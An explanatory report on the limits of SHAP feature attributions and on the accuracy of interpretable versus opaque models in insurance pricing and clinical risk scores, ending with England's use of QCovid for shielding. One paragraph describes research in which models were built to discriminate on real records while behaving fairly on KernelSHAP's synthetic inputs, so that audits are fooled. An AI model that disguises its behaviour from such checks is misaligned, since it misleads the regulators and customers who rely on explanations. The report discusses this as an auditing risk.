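Suppose the model predicts that a member will cost $900 a month and attributes $150 of that to a glipizide prescription, but the drug itself costs $10 a month (these figures are invented). If the drug's price fell by 20%, the rule would take $30 off the predicted cost, although the price cut would save only $2. Most of the $150 reflects the tests, clinic visits and hospital stays that people who take glipizide need because they have diabetes, and none of these has become cheaper. If a group had 50 such members, the insurer would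 undercharge it by $1,400 a month.

The rule can also reduce the prediction by too little. A drug that costs $1,000 a month adds a lot to a member's past spending, and the paper describes past costs as the most powerful inputs for predicting future ones. The model might therefore attribute most of the expected cost to past spending and only $50 to the prescription. A 20% price cut would save $200, but the rule would lower the prediction by only $10. A drug's share can also be negative, for example if people who take glipizide cost less than other people with diabetes. If its share were −$20, multiplying by 0.8 would give −$16, so the price cut would raise the predicted cost by $4.

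Lumiata's choice of inputs makes these errors likely. For individual drugs, the model used the logarithm of how often each drug code appeared, without a price, so a lower price for the same drug wouldn't change this input. The insurer's existing formula handles the problem better because it has a separate annual trend for pharmacy costs. An actuary can estimate the saving from the expected number of prescriptions, the price of each and the 20% cut.

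Kshirsagar and colleagues also suggest using SHAP to find costly drugs that doctors could replace with cheaper ones. The same problem applies, because a cheap drug will get a large share of the attribution if only very ill people take it. In cancer research, *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* warns against treating SHAP's popularity as evidence that it identifies causes, since SHAP shows only how a trained model weighs its inputs.

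### The choice of reference group

The $450 share for diabetes comes from comparing the member with someone who has neither condition. A diabetes clinic might use the same model to compare the same member with patients who have diabetes without heart failure, whose predicted cost is $600. Diabetes then gets nothing, because everyone in the comparison has it, and heart failure gets $900.

Analysts often use the average prediction for a sample of the training data as the reference. Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody may have a prediction equal to this average, so the comparison may not be with any realistic person. They also describe Merrick and Taly's proposal to choose a reference group that suits the question. An insurer could compare an employer with others in its industry, and a doctor could compare a patient with others on the ward. This answers the objection well if the user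 knows which group the analyst chose, but a screen that shows only "diabetes: +$450" omits that information.

### Inputs that overlap

In claims data, one illness can appear in many columns. Lumiata's model counted diagnoses under several coding systems, so a member's diabetes could affect many inputs.

Suppose the two-condition data gains a column for a drug that everyone with diabetes takes and nobody else does. The column adds no information, and the model's predictions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues work out how the attributions change if the method takes into account that either column reveals the other. Applied to this example, their formula gives $183 each to diabetes and the drug, or $367 together, and $733 to heart failure. Without the drug column, diabetes had $450 and heart failure had $650. The shares change because heart failure adds more to the prediction when diabetes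 is already accounted for. That used to be the case in half of the possible orders, but now heart failure comes after at least one of the two diabetes columns in two-thirds of them.

Treating the two columns as one input restores the original shares. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends grouping inputs this way in cancer patients' records, for example by summarising repeated laboratory results as one trend. Someone still has to decide which inputs to group, and that decision affects the explanation.

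When two inputs are linked, such as a diabetes diagnosis and a diabetes drug, a feature attribution method can either ignore the link or account for it, a choice Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22. A method that ignores the link has to run the model on unrealistic patients, such as someone who takes the drug but doesn't have diabetes. The model wasn't trained on such patients, so its predictions for them may be meaningless, yet the method includes them in its average. Accounting for the link avoids this but requires a second model of how the inputs relate to each other. It can also give credit to an input that the first model never uses, because that input helps to predict one that the model does use. This is useful to someone looking for stand-ins for race or sex.

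Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, make the version of SHAP that accounts for links between inputs easier to calculate. They train a neural network to estimate the model's average prediction when only some of a person's inputs are known. This reduces the need for unrealistic patients, but users still have to decide whether an input the model doesn't use should get credit for a prediction.

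A dishonest developer could exploit the unrealistic patients that KernelSHAP creates. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic records but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's odd combinations. The explanations made the models look fair. This is a small risk for an insurer explaining its own model honestly. It matters more to regulators and customers, who may have to rely on an explanation from the company they are checking. A regulator with access to the model could avoid being misled by comparing the model's predictions for similar real applicants.

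### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Overlapping inputs can also make an explanation depend on chance. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model may rely mostly on one of them. Retraining it on the same data with a different random seed may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the other.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can always reflect the model it explains, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. If two equally good models give a pair of inputs opposite orders of importance, a ranking that reflects each model has to change between them. The core proof takes four lines and has been checked by computer. The researchers also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

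One recommendation is to average the SHAP values from at least 25 models, which cuts reversals to below 1% and makes interchangeable inputs appear as ties. However, the average describes all the models together. If an insurer sets a rate with only one of them, that model may rely almost entirely on one of the tied inputs, in which case the explanation would be stable but wrong about that rate. The insurer could avoid this mismatch by averaging the models' predictions too.

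Some results on health data look more encouraging. *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost, Bi-GRU with attention* reports an average correlation of 0.91 between SHAP rankings from five parts of an insurance claims dataset. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* found similar stability for the top five inputs on two diabetes datasets, where glucose and BMI were always the top two.

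These results suggest that overall rankings are often steady, especially when a few inputs are much stronger than the rest. But a high correlation can hide the change a customer would notice most. If the top two of ten inputs swap places, the rank correlation is still 0.99. The claims study also compared SHAP's top ten inputs with those from permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after an analyst shuffles one input's values. The two lists shared about eight.

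Overall rankings are also a poor guide to how stable the shares are for one patient. The oncology review warns that individual SHAP values can vary substantially when researchers resample the data, particularly if the outcome is rare, and recommends reporting a range. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes software that averages SHAP values over many models, weighting the better predictors more heavily, and adds confidence intervals. An underwriter would probably treat a share of "$450, range $100 to $800" more carefully than $450 alone.

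### Different methods, different answers

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution at work, and 21 said they often saw methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. On a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs' importance for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse with more inputs and more complex models, though LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images.

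Some disagreement between methods is harmless. For a BMI of 40, LIME's weight near zero and SHAP's large share are both correct, because LIME describes the effect of small changes and SHAP compares the person with an average. But users have to know which question they are asking, and many did not in a second study by Krishna and colleagues, which showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked with or researched machine learning. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

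*Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* calculated Shapley values in several ways to explain the same chemistry models, and the patterns of feature importance differed in three of four cases. A report that gives SHAP values should therefore also say which algorithm produced them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to train models so that different attribution methods give similar explanations. It treats these explanations as one check among several, which is sensible because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

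### When the deciding input scores zero

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can assign importance to inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows how this happens in a decision tree with two yes-or-no inputs.

| A | B | Prediction |
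|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

For a person with "yes" for both A and B, the prediction is 1, and it would be 1 whatever B was. If all four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 0.75. Adding A first raises it from 0.75 to 1, and adding A after B lowers it from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so A gets a share of zero. Adding B first raises the prediction from 0.75 to 1.25, and adding B second has no effect, so B gets the average of the two changes, 0.25. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to B, which made no difference to this person's prediction. Létoffé and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in models whose predictions change smoothly.

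*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses the defence that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. The defence is correct about the calculation, because B does affect the model's predictions for people with "no" for A, and SHAP takes those people into account. The paper replies that earlier researchers had promised a score of zero for any input without influence, and that it is hard to find a meaning for the scores that wouldn't mislead users. A patient who heard that B had raised their score would reasonably conclude that their result depended on B.

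*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the fault lies in the average predictions SHAP puts into Shapley's formula, not in the formula itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also proposes a replacement. In the corrected version Létoffé and colleagues describe, a set of inputs has a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the decision tree, A then gets 1 and B gets 0.

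Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected rankings with those from ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets, using a scale from 0 for no overlap among the top inputs to 1 for a perfect match. The average overlap was below 0.5 on eight datasets, but it was 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for that dataset.

The corrected scores would be less useful to an insurer that wants to divide a predicted cost between a member's conditions. For the member with diabetes and heart failure, neither condition alone guarantees a prediction of $1,500, but the two together do, so each gets a score of 0.5. The insurer can tell from these scores that the prediction depends on both conditions, but not that heart failure adds more to it.

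### Finding out what would change a prediction

People often want an explanation to help them get a better result next time, but a positive share doesn't mean that raising an input would raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2. Because the average score is 0, x gets a share of +2. The person might then try to increase x, which would lower the score.

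Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The shares must add up to the full difference between the person's prediction and the reference average, and when a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's share must depend only on its own curve. SHAP meets both conditions. For a flexible type of model, such as a neural network, it is possible to construct a model that combines any share for an input with any behaviour near the person's values. The share alone therefore can't reliably show whether raising the input would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged.

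The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used SHAP to guess which direction of change in an input would raise a prediction and whether the model was sensitive to that input. SHAP did little better than chance in almost all the tests. LIME and other methods that examine small changes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The experiments did not include boosted trees like Lumiata's, and the theorem does not apply to linear models, for which these methods work.

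A more reliable approach is to change the input and run the model again. Software can quickly try 20 blood pressures for one patient and plot the predictions. Changing many inputs together takes far more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell, over 90% of the time, whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten inputs.

For the member with diabetes and heart failure, removing diabetes from the record lowers the model's prediction by $700, from $1,500 to $800. The SHAP share of $450 does not measure this change. Neither the $700 nor the $450 measures how much the insurer would save by preventing diabetes.

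## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

An insurer or hospital that doesn't trust post-hoc explanations can use an interpretable model, which people can follow without them. This model may be less accurate than an opaque one. The accuracy gap is the difference, on a specified measure, between the best opaque model and the best interpretable model that a team can build from the same data for the same task.

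Researchers can easily overstate the accuracy gap by comparing a carefully tuned boosted model with a hastily built regression, or by giving the black-box model inputs that the interpretable model lacks. MassMutual may have overstated it by comparing its random forest with a Cox model but not with a GAM.

The measured accuracy gap also depends on the test data. Many studies test on a random sample of their records, so the training and test data come from the same years. If 2017 had a bad flu season, a flexible model can learn that and do well on other records from 2017, but this won't help it predict 2019. Testing on later data is closer to how insurers and hospitals use their models.

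### When a better ranking changes nothing

Clinical studies usually report the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models as a difference in AUC. AUC gives equal weight to every pair of patients it compares, including pairs whom staff would treat the same way. Suppose a ward has ten patients, two of whom will get worse, and the nurses can watch only the three with the highest scores. If both of the patients who will get worse are in the top three, their ranks within it affect the AUC but not which patients the nurses watch.

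| Model | Ranks of the two patients who get worse | AUC | Caught in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 8 | 0.63 | 1 |
| B | 1 and 5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 0.88 | 2 |

Model B has a much higher AUC than model A, but the nurses would catch one patient with either. Model C's AUC is only slightly higher than B's, yet they would catch two patients with it. A hospital therefore needs to compare models at the threshold it will use. This is different for insurers that set a separate price for each customer, because almost any change in a prediction changes a price.

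### Alarms on hospital wards

With early warning scores, the accuracy gap does change decisions. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven American hospital campuses. The scores predicted which ward patients would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. eCART, a gradient boosting model, had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.829 for NEWS, a points score that nurses can add up by hand. The researchers matched eCART's alarm thresholds to the two that hospitals use with NEWS.

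| Threshold | Score | Stays with an alarm | Deteriorations caught, of 16,693 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | NEWS | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Moderate risk | eCART | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| High risk | NEWS | 51,491 | 11,238 |
| High risk | eCART | 46,682 | 12,711 |

At the moderate threshold, eCART and NEWS caught almost the same number of patients, but eCART raised alarms in 41,540 fewer stays. Nurses would have had about five alarms for each deterioration caught with eCART, compared with eight with NEWS. At the high threshold, eCART caught 1,473 more patients with fewer alarms.

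This lead is not a measure of the accuracy gap, because eCART has dozens more inputs. They include trends, such as a patient's highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. NEWS2, the updated version of NEWS, uses only vital signs and leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) points out. A GAM could use all of these, but the study did not include one. (AgileMD, the company behind eCART, is also among the authors' affiliations.)

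An opaque score can also be worse than a simple one. The Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary AI score from a large supplier of hospital record systems, had an AUC of 0.808. At the moderate threshold, it raised more alarms than NEWS and caught fewer of the patients who deteriorated. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the Epic score, because clinicians could see it during the study. If they acted on a correct warning and the patient recovered, the study would have counted that warning as a false alarm. In earlier studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt, the Epic score seemed to do better than NEWS.

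*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) compared the boosted model with an older version of eCART that is a logistic regression. On 205,946 new admissions to 21 hospitals in 2023 and 2024, the boosted model had an AUC of 0.828 and the regression had 0.768, almost the same as NEWS at 0.767. But the gap varied widely between health systems. On older records from one system, the boosted model had an AUC of 0.872 and the regression had 0.754, while in the largest system the regression was slightly ahead, at 0.812 to 0.807. A hospital therefore can't assume that the average gap applies to its own patients. The study also doesn't show how well a GAM would do with all 97 of the boosted model's inputs.

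Some of the accuracy that hand-calculated scores lose may be recoverable without an opaque model. *MultiCardioNet* summarises a review of six studies in which statistical and machine-learning models had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for points scores. The models raised 4.9 alarms for each true case they found, compared with 7.1 for the points scores. Because the models included statistical ones, the difference partly reflects the accuracy lost by keeping a score simple enough to add up by hand.

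### A test on 273,402 life insurance claims

Luteijn and colleagues used records from 2012 to 2019 to compare models with the same six inputs: age, sex, smoking status, policy size, time since the policy began and calendar year. They tested the models on a random fifth of the data and, separately, on 2018 and 2019 after training on the earlier years.

They measured accuracy by Poisson deviance, which compares actual and predicted deaths in each group of policies:

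deviance = 2 × [actual × log(actual ÷ predicted) − (actual − predicted)]

If a table predicts 20 deaths and 30 people die, the deviance is 4.3. A model that predicts 28 gets 0.14, and one that predicts 30 gets 0. An error of ten deaths counts for less in a larger group, where chance causes bigger swings, so a prediction of 200 with 210 actual deaths gives only 0.49. Predicting too many deaths makes the deviance worse even if the model ranks everyone correctly, but it doesn't change the AUC.

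The results below are reductions in average deviance compared with a standard American insurance table from 2015, so higher is better.

| Model | Random split | 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.0466 | 0.0373 |
| GAM | 0.0469 | 0.0368 |
| Boosted linear model | 0.0516 | 0.0323 |
| GAM with detected interactions | 0.0545 | 0.0410 |
| XGBoost, starting from the GAM | 0.0563 | 0.0436 |

To build the GAM with interactions, the researchers first fitted a GAM without any. They trained XGBoost to correct its errors and ranked pairs of inputs by how useful they were to XGBoost. They then built a new GAM with the top pairs. One pair was policy size and time since the policy began. For policies above $100,000, death rates start low and rise over the years as the effect of the initial medical checks wears off. Smaller policies involve fewer checks, and their death rates have hardly any such rise.

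On the later years, the GAM with interactions achieved 94% of XGBoost's improvement over the table, and the plain GLM achieved 86%. For an insurer that already uses a GAM, adding the interactions gave 62% of the further improvement available from XGBoost, down from about 80% on the random split. The study doesn't convert any of these differences into prices or profits. Some of each model's improvement over the table may come from newer data, because the table is based on deaths from 2002 to 2009, projected forward to 2015.

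Luteijn and colleagues call XGBoost a black box, but they limited it to interactions between pairs of inputs, so an actuary could plot its corrections on at most 15 surfaces. The surfaces would be jagged, but an insurer could still understand the model while using it. Deeper trees might have widened the accuracy gap. The boosted linear model improved on both tests when the researchers let three inputs interact.

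The boosted linear model, shown in the table in its three-input version, starts as a simple GLM, and XGBoost then adjusts the GLM's weights for each person. It beat the plain GLM and GAM on the random split but came last on the later years, so an insurer that had tested only on random rows would have thought it was an improvement. Luteijn and colleagues suspect that its boosted part could not continue a trend over time. A tree trained on data up to 2017 treats 2018 and 2019 as if they were 2017. The ordinary XGBoost models have the same limitation but still came first, perhaps because they started from a better GLM or GAM and had less left to correct.

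The researchers conclude that an insurer with this much data faces a trade-off between transparency and accuracy. They add that health insurers usually have too few claims in the detailed groups they want to price, so actuaries must judge which patterns are real, and a transparent model lets them do so. This is plausible, but the study did not repeat the comparison with fewer claims.

### Intensive care and family doctors' records

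The gap is often small on hospital data when both kinds of model get the same inputs. On MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, XGBoost's AUC for predicting deaths and long stays was only 0.002 to 0.009 higher than an explainable boosting machine's. Both models used 465 inputs from the first 24 hours of 35,128 patients' stays. Cutting the inputs to 14 had a larger effect, lowering the AUC for deaths by 0.014 to 0.027 for both GAMs and opaque models. These figures come from models trained and tested on random splits of the same records. For predicting readmission, an interpretable model with 67 inputs performed about as well as gradient boosting, even after doctors had removed the parts they found implausible.

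In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) used English family doctors' records to predict emergency hospital admissions over a year among people aged 65 or over. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network on 570,125 patients. The regression used LASSO, which sets the weights of less useful inputs to zero, and the network also took account of the order and timing of events. On 63,347 other patients, the regression had an AUC of 0.733, the forest 0.710 and the network 0.702.

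There are reasons for caution about the interpretable model's apparently clear win. In cross-validation, where the researchers repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the training data and tested on the rest, the forest had scored higher than the regression (0.734 to 0.705). Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the results barely varied between repetitions and the final test patients came from the same population and period. Between the two stages, the researchers changed how they weighted patients, which may have helped the regression or hurt the forest. They also report that the forest ranked patients worse than chance at 42% of doctors' practices. This is hard to reconcile with its overall AUC of 0.710, even though many practices had few patients.

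Aslam and colleagues recommend the regression partly for its calibration. Its calibration slope was 0.817, compared with 0.759 for the forest and 0.391 for the network. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. However, the average difference between predicted and observed risk was slightly larger for the regression, at 1.3 percentage points, than for the forest (0.9) or the network (0.8). The researchers describe the regression as ready for use without correction, but they recalibrated it before measuring these figures. It has 548 non-zero weights, so a doctor could look up any one of them but would not have time to read them all.

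### The older reviews

A 2019 review of 145 comparisons found that machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression in clinical prediction. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, explain why this did not settle the question. The review compared only AUCs, because 56 of its 71 studies did not report calibration and only one reported whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm. More than half of the studies did not clearly describe how they had tuned their models.

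Clinical datasets are also often too small for complex models to show an advantage. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression to perform stably. In a dataset with few deaths, the forest may therefore be less accurate than regression even if the true pattern is complicated. But 73% of clinical models based on regression also used fewer patients than recommended, according to another review they cite.

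### Many models, about equally good

There is also a theoretical reason to expect small gaps. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to how often very different models fit the same data about equally well. He named this after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

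error of the model ≤ lowest error + tolerance

If the best possible model has an error of 0.200 and the user accepts a tolerance of 0.005, every model with an error of up to 0.205 belongs to the set.

Clinical data often produce large sets of models that predict almost equally well. One reason is that many inputs overlap, so accurate models can rely on different ones. Another is that outcomes also depend on things nobody recorded. If 30% of patients with identical records die, no model can do better than give them all a risk of 30%, and a simple model may already come close. Cynthia Rudin and others argue that a large set probably includes a model simple enough for people to follow. RiskSLIM could have built roughly 38 billion five-input scores from the census data. If even one in a million were accurate enough to belong to the set, users would have about 38,000 to choose from.

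A large set of near-best models may not include a simple one, so someone still has to search for one and test it. That search can succeed only partly, as with the fall-risk form, whose new weights closed more than half of the gap to XGBoost but not all of it.

Models in the same set can also disagree about individuals. Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* describes a test of 19 methods for predicting heart disease and stroke. A patient with a risk of about 10% on a conventional calculator could have a risk as low as 2.9% on another model. Some of the models were worse because they treated patients whose records ended early as if they had stayed healthy. But Hu and colleagues warn that a single method can also give the same person very different risks when researchers apply it to different samples of the same size, especially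 small ones. An interpretable model can be unstable in this way too, and a patient can see how it calculated a risk of 10% without learning that an equally good model would have given 5%.

### Where simple models fall behind

The argument for interpretable models is weakest for images and text. A blood pressure of 180 means much the same in every patient's record, but the brightness of one pixel means little by itself because that pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and a lung in the next, so a GAM with one curve per pixel would be useless. Hu and colleagues, who are sceptical about machine learning on ordinary clinical tables, accept that it is clearly better for images and text. Developers can first turn images and text into readable inputs, as the HACHI team did with doctors' notes, but the simple model then can't use any information those inputs leave out.

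Very large samples also help complex models, because rare combinations of inputs occur often enough to learn from. They make small gaps between models easier to detect, too. Churpek and colleagues had almost 133 million sets of scores in their older records, enough to estimate the boosted model's AUC to within about 0.001. But a hospital may still decide that a difference of 0.005 is too small to matter, however large the sample.

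Newer models called tabular foundation models are designed to overcome the shortage of data. They are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) describes one of them, TabPFN, which makes predictions for a new dataset without changing its weights. The third version of TabPFN can handle up to a million training rows.

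So far, TabPFN's advantage over simple models on clinical tables is usually small. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), the AUCs of TabPFN and logistic regression were within 0.016 of each other on eight of nine datasets, and the regression was ahead on two of those eight. On the ninth, which covered kidney disease, TabPFN scored 0.818 and the regression 0.688, so a team that chose the regression because it assumed a small gap would have lost a lot of accuracy. The newest model doesn't always win on large datasets either. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN's third version beat XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease but lost on two large intensive care databases, scoring 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other.

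For some outcomes, the gaps are wider when the black-box model is trained on long health records and can use the order of thousands of diagnoses, prescriptions and tests. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces results for one such foundation model, CLMBR. For outcomes such as long hospital stays and readmission, CLMBR had an average AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.774 for gradient boosting and 0.719 for logistic regression. For new diagnoses, logistic regression had the highest average AUC at 0.749, followed by boosting at 0.719 and CLMBR at 0.707, though boosting did best on a measure that puts more weight on finding rare cases.

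Larger models have predicted disease better than XGBoost. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a model with 2.4 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.911 for bladder cancer, compared with 0.819 for XGBoost. At thresholds that flagged 1% of people without the cancer, the larger model found 30% of cases and XGBoost found 12.5%. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), a foundation model predicted cancer better three years before diagnosis than XGBoost did one year before. Neither comparison included a GAM, but a GAM would probably have done no better than XGBoost with the same inputs.

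## Whether users understand scores and explanations

A more accurate score helps patients and customers only if the people who use it make better decisions. Researchers can test a company's claim that non-technical staff can interpret its model by giving some of those staff the output and measuring what they do. Several teams have run such experiments on clinicians and members of the public.

### What to measure

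The simplest outcome to test is understanding. A nurse who understands a relative factor of 1.5 can apply it to a baseline risk of 4% and get 6%, and someone who understands a model can predict its output for a new case. Another outcome is correct reliance, which means following a score when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Researchers often test error detection separately, by including cases that the model gets badly wrong. They can also test whether people make better decisions with the score or explanation than without it. Orgad and colleagues similarly propose that interpretability research should lead to useful actions that people would not otherwise have taken.

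How often people agree with a model is a poor measure of whether they rely on it correctly. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients and gets 80 right. Three doctors see its answers and can override them.

| Doctor | Overrides | Model's errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
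| C | 20 | 15 | 5 | 90 |

Doctors B and C agree with the model equally often, but C judges 22 more patients correctly than B does. All three doctors might rate their trust in the model at four out of five.

Studies often ask users to rate how well they understand and trust an explanation, because collecting ratings costs less than testing decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave high ratings for understandability and trust to a method that highlights parts of a medical image. The ratings don't show whether the method would have improved the clinicians' diagnoses.

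User ratings can reveal that an explanation's format is unreadable. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, started with 301 logical rules for predicting arm swelling after breast cancer treatment. AI experts usually consider such rules explainable. The researchers showed people the raw rules, a chart of the main factors and a list of those factors, and the results suggested that people found the chart and list more interpretable and useful than the raw rules. But they scored each factor by how often it appeared in the rules that applied to the patient, so a doctor could find the chart clear and still not know from the score whether a factor had raised or lowered the risk.

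### Relative and absolute risk

Someone can understand what a factor of 10 means and still not know how much it matters, because that depends on the baseline risk. If one condition multiplies a risk of 1 in 100,000 by 10, it adds 9 cases per 100,000 people. If another multiplies a risk of 1 in 50 by 1.5, it adds 1,000 cases per 100,000.

| Baseline per 100,000 | Factor | New risk per 100,000 | Extra cases per 100,000 |
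|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The smaller factor corresponds to about 111 times as many extra cases, but a patient who heard only the factors would probably worry more about the first condition. Underwriters are less likely to make this mistake because they apply the factor to a table that contains the baseline.

QCovid, a British model that predicts the risk of severe COVID-19, gives users both an absolute and a relative risk. In a sample result from the official record, DHSC and NHS Digital's *QCovid algorithm*, a patient has a 0.0102% risk of dying after a positive test, or about 10 in 100,000. The patient also has a relative risk of 1.1 compared with someone of the same age and sex who has no other risk factors.

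In *What I know so far about QCovid, Shielding and Gestational Diabetes* (2021), a family doctor in Swindon entered the details of a 35-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a BMI of 31 into QCovid. Her absolute risk of catching the virus and dying was 1 in 9,709, or about 10 in 100,000, but her relative risk was 17. The two absolute figures come from different versions of the model and measure slightly different things. Dividing her absolute risk by 17 gives about 1 in 165,000 for a woman of her age with no risk factors.

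A doctor's opinion of one woman's case depended on whether the doctor considered her relative or absolute risk. Her relative risk was high enough for the government to advise her to stay at home, a policy called shielding. But the doctor calculated from her absolute risk that nearly 10,000 women like her would have to shield perfectly to prevent one death, and so thought the argument for shielding was much weaker.

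A good reason not to give absolute risk alone is that it goes out of date faster than relative risk. The chance of dying from COVID-19 changed with the number of infections, new variants and growing immunity. DHSC and NHS Digital therefore describe the tool as mainly a guide to relative risk. Minutes published by the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2023) show that a group planning the tool had agreed to use relative instead of absolute risks, and risk bands instead of individual scores. Insurers deal with the same problem by updating their table of absolute risks and keeping the relative risk factor, but patients don't have such a table.

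### Effective age

Another way to express a relative factor is as an effective age, the age at which an average person has the same risk. If the logarithm of the death rate rises by a constant amount with each year of age, then

effective age = actual age + log(factor) ÷ slope

With a slope of 0.1, doubling the death rate adds 6.9 years, so a 50-year-old with a factor of 2 has the death rate of an average 57-year-old. A factor of 1.5 adds about 4 years, and a factor of 0.8 subtracts about 2.

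An effective age is easy to grasp because people already have some sense of how risk rises with age, but they may still misread it. A 50-year-old with an effective age of 57 might expect to die seven years early. Modig and colleagues calculated that doubling all death rates at that age shortens life by only about five years.

The answer also depends heavily on the slope. The same doubling adds almost 10 years if the slope is 0.07, but 35 years if the risk hardly rises with age and the slope is 0.02. It would be absurd to tell a healthy 25-year-old that their effective age is 60. Anyone who uses effective ages should therefore calculate the slope for each outcome and age range.

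### How England chose people to shield

In February 2021, NHS Digital, which ran the English health service's national data systems, used the QCovid risk score to find more people for the Shielded Patient List. People on the list got earlier vaccination and advice to shield. The score comes from a Cox model, so its factors multiply a baseline risk.

NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* gives the two thresholds set by England's chief medical officer and other senior doctors: an absolute risk of at least 0.5% of catching the virus and dying, and a relative risk of at least 10. A person needed to meet only one, as *Shielding*, a training course for GPs, explains (Hazell, Leach and Dhillon, 2021). The 35-year-old woman qualified on relative risk alone, since the absolute threshold was nearly 50 times her risk. An 80-year-old with an absolute risk of 1% would qualify even if that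 was only twice the normal risk for their age.

The exercise added 1.5 million people to a list of 2.2 million, according to the Office for National Statistics. *Quarter of a million under 40s prioritised for vaccination by QCovid*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, reports that about 275,000 of those added were under 40, 577,000 were between 40 and 69, and 683,000 were 70 or over. It does not report how many met each threshold, but the relative threshold probably accounts for most of the youngest group, because few people under 40 would have had a 1 in 200 chance of catching the virus and dying.

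The list combined early vaccination, which is a small burden for a low-risk woman, with advice to stay at home for weeks, which may be a large one. Harries, Kanani and Benger (2021) told GPs in *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* that the letter to patients would describe the list as the easiest way to ensure earlier vaccination and emphasise that shielding was voluntary. The Swindon doctor also thought an early vaccine was reasonable for these women. A low threshold made sense for vaccination, but the government could have set a separate, higher one for advice to stay at home.

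### Wrong and missing data

Soon after the letters went out, healthy young women began asking why they had received one. Many had previously had gestational diabetes, high blood sugar that develops in pregnancy and can resolve after birth. QCovid had no input for it, so NHS Digital counted it as type 2 diabetes. In the Swindon doctor's example, ticking the box for type 2 diabetes raised the relative risk from 1.7 to 17, so a single code could move a woman from well below the threshold to well above it.

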